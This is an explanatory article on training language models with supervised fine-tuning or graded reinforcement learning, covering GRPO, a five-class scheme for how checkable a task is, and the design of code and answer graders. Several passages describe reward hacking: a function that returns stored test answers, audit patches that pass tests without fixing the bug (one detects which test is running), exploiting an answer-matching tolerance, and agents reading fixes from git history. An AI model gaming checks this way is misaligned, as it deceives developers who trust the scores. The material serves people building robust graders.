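# Code Graders, LLM-Judge Rubrics and Demonstrations: Choosing How to Train a Language Model on a Task

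## How rewards and demonstrations train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which produces a model that continues documents but does not yet follow instructions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training with rewards, gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions usually come in lists. Post-training is the later work that turns such a model into one that answers questions, writes code or runs searches.

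Developers can teach a model a task in two basic ways during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect demonstrations, which are examples of good answers or sequences of actions, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, makes its own attempts at the task. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollouts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program, such as a suite of software tests, or an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the rollout and scores it, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The reward is a number computed from the grader's output, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

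A small programming task is enough to follow both routes: write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers.

### Training on a written answer

For SFT, a programmer writes a correct median function. The training software runs the prompt and the programmer's code through the policy and reads off, at each position, the probability that the policy gave to the token the programmer actually wrote. It then adjusts the policy's weights so that these probabilities go up. The quantity it minimizes is the loss:

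L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the demonstration's token at position t, and π is the probability under the policy. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so training makes the largest corrections where the policy would probably have written something else. Verma reports an uneventful run of this kind, in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. If the loss is a per-token average in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of a demonstrated token rose from about 0.28 to about 0.74.

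Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects the model at every token, so training is stable and takes little compute. But the loss measures only how closely the model's predictions match the demonstration. If the programmer who wrote the demonstration sorted the list first, a model that favors another correct method gets no credit. Training also reinforces any bug in the demonstration as strongly as the correct lines.

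Training also differs from use, because the policy always predicts the next token after the programmer's own text in training but has to continue from its own text in use. One odd choice early on can lead to text unlike any demonstration. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, note that the errors can compound and that SFT shares this problem with behavior cloning, the older form of imitation in reinforcement learning research.

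A model trained by imitation can also copy the form of a skill without learning the decision behind it. Verma trained a search agent on thousands of traces in which an expert searched, found the results inadequate, and searched again with a better query. On a real question, the agent wrote a well-formed query, got mediocre results, and answered without searching again.

### Training on scored attempts

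For reinforcement learning, someone has to write tests, such as a few lists with known medians, instead of the median function itself. The policy then produces eight rollouts from the same prompt. They differ because the software draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. The grader runs each function against the tests and returns 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of the eight functions passes.

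Training tries to maximize the expected reward of the policy's own outputs, E[r(x, y)], where the policy itself generates y. To do so it has to know whether a given rollout did well or badly, and that calls for a point of comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets one from an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the extra network and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The comparison yields the rollout's advantage:

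Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the group's standard deviation.

In the example, μ is 1/8, or 0.125. When every reward is 0 or 1 and k of G rollouts succeed, the population standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, the form Bay and Yearick (2026) use throughout *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Here σ is √7 / 8, or 0.33. The successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, with one strong push up balancing seven weak pushes down.

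To update the weights, the software then multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability (the direction to move the weights to make the rollout more likely), averages over the group, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of it. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 for each of 32 questions at every step.

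In the basic method, with one score per rollout, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the successful median function contains a pointless loop, training makes the loop's tokens more likely too. Training can remove the loop only over many groups, as the loop also appears in failed rollouts. This method provides much less information than SFT and takes more compute, because the policy must write eight full functions before the grader can return eight numbers.

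### Groups that teach nothing

The advantages depend heavily on how the group splits:

| Successes in 8 | Mean reward | σ | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

If all eight functions fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a group, and the computing time spent generating it is wasted.

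Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a group's update equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of its correct rollouts and the average gradient of its incorrect ones. The multiplier is largest, at 0.5, when the group is evenly split, and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning its rollouts all succeed or all fail. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, samples extra prompts and discards those that produce unanimous groups. This fills the batch with groups that contribute to the update, but it doesn't help with a task the policy never solves. The policy's pass rate, the share of its rollouts that succeed, therefore limits what it can learn from a reward.

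*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by σ biases training by weighting questions according to their difficulty, and the variant known as Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Bay and Yearick's formulas give a group with one success in eight a multiplier 0.66 times that of an evenly split group with the division, and 0.44 times without it. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight than Dr. GRPO on very hard and very easy questions.

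Dividing by σ also magnifies small differences in score when the grader awards fractional marks, as LLM judges often do. If seven rollouts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the advantages are −0.38 and 2.65, the same as for seven broken functions and one that worked. A difference of 0.01, which might be only noise in the judge's marking, therefore changes the policy as much as the difference between failure and success.

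### From human preferences to automatic checks

Early work used human preferences to train models when nobody could write the reward as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which they preferred. They trained a network, called a reward model, to predict the answers, and trained the policy against its predictions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a backflip. The approach suited tasks in which people can recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3. They used SFT on demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to human rankings, then trained against that model with PPO. Their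 labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expects people to see it as the bridge to later reward-based methods.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. They named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while acknowledging earlier work that had done much the same for mathematics alone. Their gains were modest. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of grade-school math problems, and the 70-billion version did not improve on that set. Adding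 a reward model's score to the correctness check made the results noisier. Two months later, DeepSeek-AI reported a far larger gain. Its R1-Zero model, trained with no SFT beforehand and rewarded only for correct results and for format, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, neural reward models were left out of the reasoning tasks because they had proved open to reward hacking in large-scale training.

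### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task. Suppose the median tests consist of three lists and the policy can read them. A function that recognizes those lists and returns stored answers passes every test without computing a median. If the rollout containing it is the only one in its group to pass, that rollout's advantage is 2.65, the same as it would be for a function that computes the median, and the update makes similar functions more probable.

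People who build training tasks worry a lot about reward hacking. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, and the interviewees consistently ranked robustness against it as the most important quality of a good task. One warned that a model might search for a published solution or, when asked to fix a bug, open later versions of the code in which someone has already fixed it.

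The training score is not a reliable check on whether answers are right, because the policy has learned to raise that score. In one of Verma's runs, the score held at 0.50 while the share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A grader's ordinary mistakes can also misdirect training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find in *Rate or Fate?* that a grader's error rates can determine whether the policy improves or gets worse.

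### The difference that decides the choice

Reinforcement learning and SFT are mathematically similar, since both change the log-probability of some text. Jiang and colleagues point out that one can write SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is zero for every output except the demonstration. Training with such a strict grader is practical because the trainer already has the demonstration, so the policy never has to find it by chance.

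With a reward, the trainer doesn't supply an answer. The grader can only score what the policy produces, so training becomes a search for outputs the grader accepts. The main attraction is that this search may find a better median function than the programmer would have written. Verma treats the demonstrator's skill as a ceiling on imitation, and a reward removes that ceiling, but the policy's own ability still limits what training can achieve. Verma found that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

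The search also doesn't favor qualities that the grader leaves out. R1-Zero's reward covered correctness and format but not readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of examples of more readable, conversational reasoning and trained on them before starting reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

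## Sorting a task by how its result can be checked

A reward is only as good as the check behind it, so the choice of training method starts with the task's output. A practical way to begin is to collect a dozen attempts of mixed quality and try to grade them, using the strictest kind of check first and a looser one only where the strict one fails. The task belongs to the first class on this list that fits:

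1. A program can check the result.
2. A reference answer exists, but it takes a language model to tell whether an output matches it.
3. Quality splits into atomic criteria, each of which asks one thing and takes a yes or a no.
4. Only a judgment of the whole answer is possible.
5. No automatic check is trustworthy.

This is a working arrangement, not an established standard, and published scales divide tasks differently. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups: problems that simple rules can grade, problems with a correct answer that takes some reasoning to recognize, and subjective tasks. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) ranks five kinds of check for coding agents that work unattended: deterministic tests, rules such as a required format, real-world results that arrive later, an LLM judge, and human approval. Macedo's advice is "do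 not pretend that level 4 is level 1", where level 4 is the LLM judge and level 1 is deterministic tests. In *Grading the Graders*, Yajie Yin (2026) ranks checks by the source of their ground truth, from a model's judgment of its own answer up to formal proof.

### The five classes

The first class includes the median function and spreadsheet edits that a script can inspect afterward. The grader is usually a test suite, an exact-match check or a script that reads the final state of the files. Reinforcement learning is the first choice for training, provided the policy sometimes succeeds. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

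A program is worth trying first because it can detect mistakes that an LLM judge misses. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 completed desktop tasks that people had also graded. The program agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the LLM judge agreed on 95. Many serious mistakes were tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, and the program could read the cells directly. But a program may check less than the task requires. For example, substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that the answer left out −2, a problem Yin calls the completeness blind spot.

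A physics problem often falls in the second class, because a policy can write the right answer in many forms. Su, Yu and colleagues found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that rule-based matching works for surprisingly few tasks, even in structured subjects. The usual grader for this class is an LLM judge that only has to compare the answer with a reference, and reinforcement learning is again the first choice for training. The judge may be only slightly better than rules. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the model of that name, model-based checking of science and mathematics answers beat a rule-based checker by 2.0% on average. The source of the reference matters more than the choice between a judge and rules. Yin argues that a reference written by another language model is not independent evidence, because both models tend to make the same kinds of error.

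An example of the third class is a reply to a hotel guest's complaint, where the reply should apologize, offer a refund and avoid blaming the guest. If a reply meets two of the three requirements, a single verdict on the whole reply gives it no credit, whereas the checklist reward in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) would give it 2/3. The usual grader for this class is an LLM judge with a rubric. The first choice of training method is reinforcement learning, but only after someone has compared the judge's verdicts with those of people. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines an atomic criterion as a question of "whether" rather than "how much", so "rate the tone from 1 to 5" doesn't qualify. A criterion isn't objective just because the answer is yes or no. To get trustworthy labels for 2,464 such judgments, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*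 (2026) had two domain experts assess each one and a senior reviewer adjudicate.

Short stories and casual conversation are in the fourth class. Criteria for a story are easy to list, but a dull story can meet them all. The usual grader is a reward model or a judge that compares two answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each response with a fixed reference response and converts the result into an estimated win rate. A sensible first choice is SFT on good examples, followed by a preference-based reward if the grader proves reliable.

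The fifth class includes advice whose value nobody can establish in time. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. People can still review a few answers, but no suitable grader exists for thousands, so demonstrations are the first choice. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly said that SFT is more practical when good examples are easy to produce and a reliable grader is not.

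### Wei's verifier's law

Wei's essay is mainly about a broader claim, the "verifier's law". It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties, which look like this for three different tasks:

| Property | Median function | Encyclopedia essay | Forecast of an election six weeks away |
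|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Mostly on facts, less on emphasis | Yes, after the count |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Yes | No, fact-checking can take longer than writing | No, it takes six weeks |
| Scalability: many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with LLM judges | Yes, one result scores any number of forecasts |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | If the tests are thorough | Depends on the judge | No, a lucky guess scores well |
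| Continuous reward: answers can be ranked | Yes, by share of tests passed | Yes, by share of claims that hold up | Yes, by the probability given to the winner |

Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the last property and suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples. That gives a smooth measure of a model's progress, but it doesn't help GRPO when every attempt at a prompt fails.

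A task's place in the table can change because, as Wei points out, preparation can make checking easier. A competition math problem is trivial to check with the answer key, and a good set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading the code. Preparation sometimes helps only a little, as with "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players confirms many answers but not the obscure ones. Preparation also costs money. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, while one company estimated that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Given those figures, spending another few hundred dollars on a better answer key is easy to justify.

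The evidence for the law is weaker than its popularity suggests. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Because the benchmarks include hardly any hard-to-verify tasks, they cannot show that such tasks are harder to train.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Where and What to Reward?*, training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat, scored by a reward model without reference answers. On a standard set of 500 math problems, the starting model scored 71.6%, the math-trained copy 79.8% and the chat-trained copy 79.2%. On harder competition problems, the math-trained copy scored 14.3%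 and the chat-trained copy 11.7%. On a conversation benchmark, the chat-trained copy won 61.2% of comparisons and the math-trained copy 29.9%.

So a checkable skill can improve a good deal without a checker, at least in a small model near the start of its training. The conversation result is less certain, because an LLM judge decided those comparisons and may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. The result does show that a program's reward leaves out much of what the judge favored, since a model trained with answer-checking on 46 times as many prompts reached only 30.3%.

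Andrej Karpathy takes a view close to Wei's in *Verifiability*, but he says a model must be able to start a fresh attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. Wei's list leaves out the first two conditions. A sales negotiation, for example, ends in a clear result, but nobody can rerun it eight times with the same customer.

A task can also look uncheckable because the attempts are so bad. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how 12 models released over three years each tried to reproduce the same published machine-learning experiment. Under pass-or-fail grading, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. Grading against a list of 14 requirements showed improvement from GPT-3.5 onward, but it could hardly separate the earliest attempts because they were so far off. This result comes from only one task, but it is a good reason to sort a task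 using attempts from the policy that will be trained, and to sort it again when that policy improves.

### Four reasons a task can be hard to check

The essay and the forecast in the table are both hard to check but have little else in common. A single scale from easy to hard would place them together without showing how to handle each one. *Benchmarking real work* separates tasks with an unclear goal from tasks with a clear goal that is hard to confirm. For choosing a training method, it helps to divide these tasks further by why they are hard to check.

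Some checks are expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 rollouts per training step. If an expert charges $5 to check one essay, checking that many would cost $2,560 at every step. The same money would pay for checking 512 demonstrations once, and the trainer could then reuse them without further checking. An expensive check therefore favors training on demonstrations, or training with a cheaper grader while the expert audits a sample. Of the causes that make a result hard to check, expense is the most likely to go away, since preparation and better tools lower the price.

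Other results arrive late. For forecasts, training on past events avoids the wait, provided that everything published after the prediction date is hidden from the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,120 questions. The reward was the log score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). A separate language model read the later news to establish each outcome, so a forecast moves into the second class once the event is over. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses live events instead, storing each attempt and adding the reward when the outcome is known.

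Outcomes are noisy as well as late. A baseless forecast of 95% scores −0.05 if the event happens, while a careful forecast of 80% scores −0.22. Luck averages out over thousands of questions, but *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that rewarding outcomes alone may reinforce shortcuts, and presents rubrics on the research process as a timelier signal. Replaying history works for forecasts because the event would have turned out the same whatever the model predicted. A business plan, however, changes events, and the record shows only what followed from the plan somebody carried out. Without a realistic simulation, a new plan has no outcome to score, so training has to rely on a rubric for the plan's reasoning or on demonstrations by people with a good track record.

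Experts may also disagree, and here it matters why. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, in bits, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the prompt X resolves. The shortfall, 1 − R*, is the sum of δᵣ, which comes from missing information that someone could supply, and δᵤ, which comes from matters of taste. Suppose a prompt asks for one of four equally likely prices to be converted into "dollars", without saying whether they are American or Canadian. If all eight possible answers are different and equally likely, H(Y) is 3 bits. The price resolves 2 of them, so R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y) = 2/3, and naming the currency in the prompt would raise it to 1.

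Majumdar calls tasks fully verifiable if both parts are zero, ideally verifiable if only information is missing, and unverifiable if taste plays a role. The labels are a little misleading, because they describe whether a right answer exists rather than how hard it is to recognize. A deep mathematical question can count as fully verifiable even if nobody can check the proposed proof. The distinction between missing information and taste is still useful when experts disagree. The developer can give them the missing context, such as the intended reader or the purpose of the document, and ask them again. If they now agree, that context belongs in the prompt and the task may move up to the third class. If they still disagree, the developer has to decide whose taste the reward will train the policy toward.

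The last cause is a checker less capable than the policy. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges of one another's answers on 12 benchmarks, without showing them the correct answers. Judges caught errors less often when a stronger model had written the answer. Greater ability in the judge helped on problems of medium difficulty, made little difference on easy ones, and helped on hard ones only above a certain level. A judge that works at the start of training may therefore fail later as the policy improves.

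A judge doesn't always have to match the policy, though. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult math problems and consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had gotten right. That is a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would score exactly the share that was right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, where a finished grid is quick to verify, than on tasks where checking takes the same knowledge as solving. For tasks of the second kind, such as recalling a fact, the remedy is to give the judge something the policy lacked, like the source document, a reference answer or the ability to run code. If nothing like that is available, demonstrations from people who are better at the task than the policy are safer than a judge that is no better than the policy.

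### Splitting a mixed task

Most real work falls into several classes at once. Suppose a policy has access to a company's sales database and must write a report explaining why revenue from one product fell last quarter and recommending what to do. The way to split it is to list everything a reader would rely on and run each item through the five classes separately:

| Part of the report | Check | Class |
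|---|---|---|
| Total and regional revenue | A program recomputes the figures from the same data | 1 |
| Main cause of the fall | A judge compares the stated cause with a known one | 2 |
| Support and caveats | A judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report mentions the missing records | 3 |
| Clarity and emphasis | A judge compares the whole report with another | 4 |
| Whether the recommendation would work | None; experts supply examples of sound recommendations | 5 |

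Checking tasks in the second row depends on preparing the answer in advance. In a real company, nobody may know why revenue fell, but whoever builds the training task can plant a cause in the data, for instance by removing one large customer's orders, and so know the answer from the start. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) checks answers against planted values and recomputes other figures with independent Python code, typically to within 0.0001. It also allows a judge to grade free-form parts criterion by criterion, but its reported results come from fifteen tasks that needed only programs, so they don't show how well combining programs with a judge works.

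*Claw-Eval* (2026) applies this split on a larger scale, dividing 300 agent tasks into 2,159 items, some checked by programs and others by a judge. Even the open-ended items have a reference. For a task that turns a video into a floor plan, the reference lists nine objects and ten directional relations between pairs of them, so the judge looks for particular objects instead of rating the drawing. The evidence comes from logs and saved files, not from the agent's own account of its actions.

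Changing the required output can also move parts of a task into a class that is easier to check. The data assistant in hamel.dev's *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* produces a notebook that shows its assumptions and database queries. A program can rerun those queries, which it couldn't do if the output were a paragraph about revenue. The notebook also flags what the assistant could not verify, such as 183 billing records worth $61,540 that match no known customer.

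The parts that are easiest to check may matter least to the reader. For example, a report can have every figure right and still explain nothing. Sorting only requires keeping the hard-to-check parts on the list, even those that no grader will score. Weighting the parts and combining them into one reward is a separate problem.

Each part goes through the following questions in order. The first yes among questions 2 to 5 determines its class, so any remaining questions before question 6 can be skipped.

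| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the output contain parts that need different checks? | Split it and treat each part separately | Treat it as a whole |
| 2 | Can a program check it, perhaps after someone writes tests or changes the output format? | Class 1: program, reinforcement learning | Question 3 |
| 3 | Is there an independent reference answer, or a past case with a known outcome? | Class 2: judge that sees the reference, reinforcement learning | Question 4 |
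| 4 | Do experts with the same context agree on a list of yes-or-no criteria that captures quality? | Class 3: judge with a rubric, reinforcement learning | Question 5 |
| 5 | Do they usually agree on which of two whole answers is better? | Class 4: demonstrations, then a preference-based reward | Class 5: demonstrations |
| 6 | If the grader is a model, does it reject the policy's most convincing wrong answers, at a price that allows thousands of checks? | Use it, and test it again as the policy improves | Give it references or tools, or use demonstrations |
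| 7 | Does the policy already succeed now and then? | Start training with the reward | Start with demonstrations or easier versions of the task |

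## Grading by program: tests, answer matching and state checks

When a program can check the result of a task, developers usually choose one of three deterministic graders: unit tests for code, answer matching for questions with a single final answer, and state checks for work done in files, databases or applications. All three are fast, consistent and cheap to run. But a deterministic grader that scores a result wrongly will do so every time, and training will then reinforce the mistake.

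### How the three graders work

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, as in the median example. Tasks built from existing software need two groups of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects, starts each task from the code as it stood before a past fix. The first group of tests (FAIL_TO_PASS) fails on that code and must pass once the bug is fixed. The second group (PASS_TO_PASS) already passes and must keep passing, which guards against damage to other features. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model sees the bug report and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

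In outline, such a grader looks like this:

```
function grade(rollout, task):
    repo = fresh copy of task.starting_code    # not the policy's own workspace
    apply rollout.patch to repo                # stop with an error if any part fails
    copy task.test_files into repo             # overwrites tests the policy edited
    results = run(task.must_newly_pass + task.must_keep_passing, time_limit)
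    return 1 if every test passed, otherwise 0
```

Stopping with an error matters because graders can fail silently. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that one of the audit's own scripts had applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and run the tests anyway.

In answer matching, the program first extracts the final answer, which the prompt usually asks the policy to put in a marked box. It then normalizes the answer, for example by removing spaces and writing fractions in a standard form. Finally, it compares the answer with the reference character by character, numerically within a tolerance, or with algebra software that can recognize 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 as equal.

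A state check grades the state of the environment after the policy finishes, not the policy's description of its work. Suppose the task is to file an expense report in a simulated accounting application. The grader queries the database for one new report with the right amount, date and category, then confirms that no other record changed. Like the tests that must keep passing, this second check catches unwanted changes. Without it, a policy that files the report but also deletes last month's would get full marks.

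### Correct work that graders reject

Answer matching mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. A character-by-character comparison rejects "2.0" if the reference is "2". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They accepted 78% on one of the harder sets and below 60% on general science questions. Rules often fail to recognise equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers also did worse on answers from stronger models, so a checker can become less accurate as the policy improves.

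Much of the trouble comes from trivial formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period or a line break, so any rejection is an error and no human labels are needed. The best of four checker configurations accepted 95.2% of the rewrites, and the worst accepted 53.8%. The worst was one of two settings of the same software library, and those two settings disagreed on half of the rewrites. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These percentages don't predict the error rate on a real policy's answers, because a policy doesn't produce all the variants equally often, but they show that a few lines of clean-up code can remove many errors.

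Xin also separates rejections from crashes. One of the four checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted all the others. Some training software hides this difference. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is retiring, a custom Python grader that crashes returns 0, the same score as for a wrong answer. Crashes are worth logging separately because they need a different fix.

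*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors in training with automatic rewards. It cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural-language wording, in either the response or the reference, as the main reason correct answers are rejected.

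One remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way. It averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. The gain was 3.6 points on science questions, where the rules missed more correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to match.

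But a more accurate checker can be a worse reward. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the second-look model, it became better at classifying answers, yet after about 450 training iterations the policy was getting reward for outputting a single brace or gibberish. The policy's best average was 55.6. A different trained checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, did not have this problem. Better clean-up rules are therefore the first thing to try for short numerical answers, while a second-look model is more useful when correct answers vary a lot in form.

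Unit tests can reject correct work too. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one bug in the Python tool pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

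OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An agent-assisted review flagged 200 tasks, and a panel of engineers flagged 249. In training, a task with overly strict tests gives no reward for a correct fix and full reward for guessing a hidden name.

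### Wrong work that graders accept

If the tests for the median function are [3, 1, 2], [5] and [7, 7, 7], a function that returns the mean passes all three. Such thin coverage is common. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell by up to 19.3–28.9% with 80 times as many tests. Adding tests can also introduce errors. On MBPP, a similar set, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

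Rajan measured how far a determined attacker could get on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan ran each passing patch beside the reference fix to see whether the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One patch detected which test was running and changed its behavior only there. (Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% from an earlier version of the audit, which had counted three tasks where the only patches that passed were the correct fix.)

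The 57.8% overstates the risk in ordinary training. The attacker saw part of the reference fix, but a policy in training would not. Without that help, the attacker's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be right. Only 21.8% of tasks had patches that differed from the reference on a case described in the bug report.

For training, the more relevant question is how often tests reward wrong work in practice. Rajan checked 873 solutions from the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. All had passed their tests but differed in their text from the reference fix. A language model review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, with estimates ranging from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews were counted. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. No person labeled these cases, but they suggest that a test suite with many holes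 can still reward mostly correct work, as long as the policy rarely finds the holes. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to find them, because it searches for whatever the grader accepts.

Answer matching can also accept wrong answers. One of the checkers Xin tested allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Averaged over all sizes, it accepted 16% of these wrong answers. That average obscures the size threshold, which the policy could exploit on any counting problem with a large answer.

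Even formal proof checking cannot guarantee that a formal statement expresses the intended problem. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certifies only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were vacuously true and others that could not be proved.

### Leaked answers and altered graders

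Thorough tests don't help if the policy can look up the answer. In coding tasks, the answer usually leaks through git, the software that most projects use to record every version of their code. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that SWE-Bench Pro resets each project to the version before the fix, but the project's history remains available unless someone removes it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents on SWE-bench Verified finding later versions of the code in that history.

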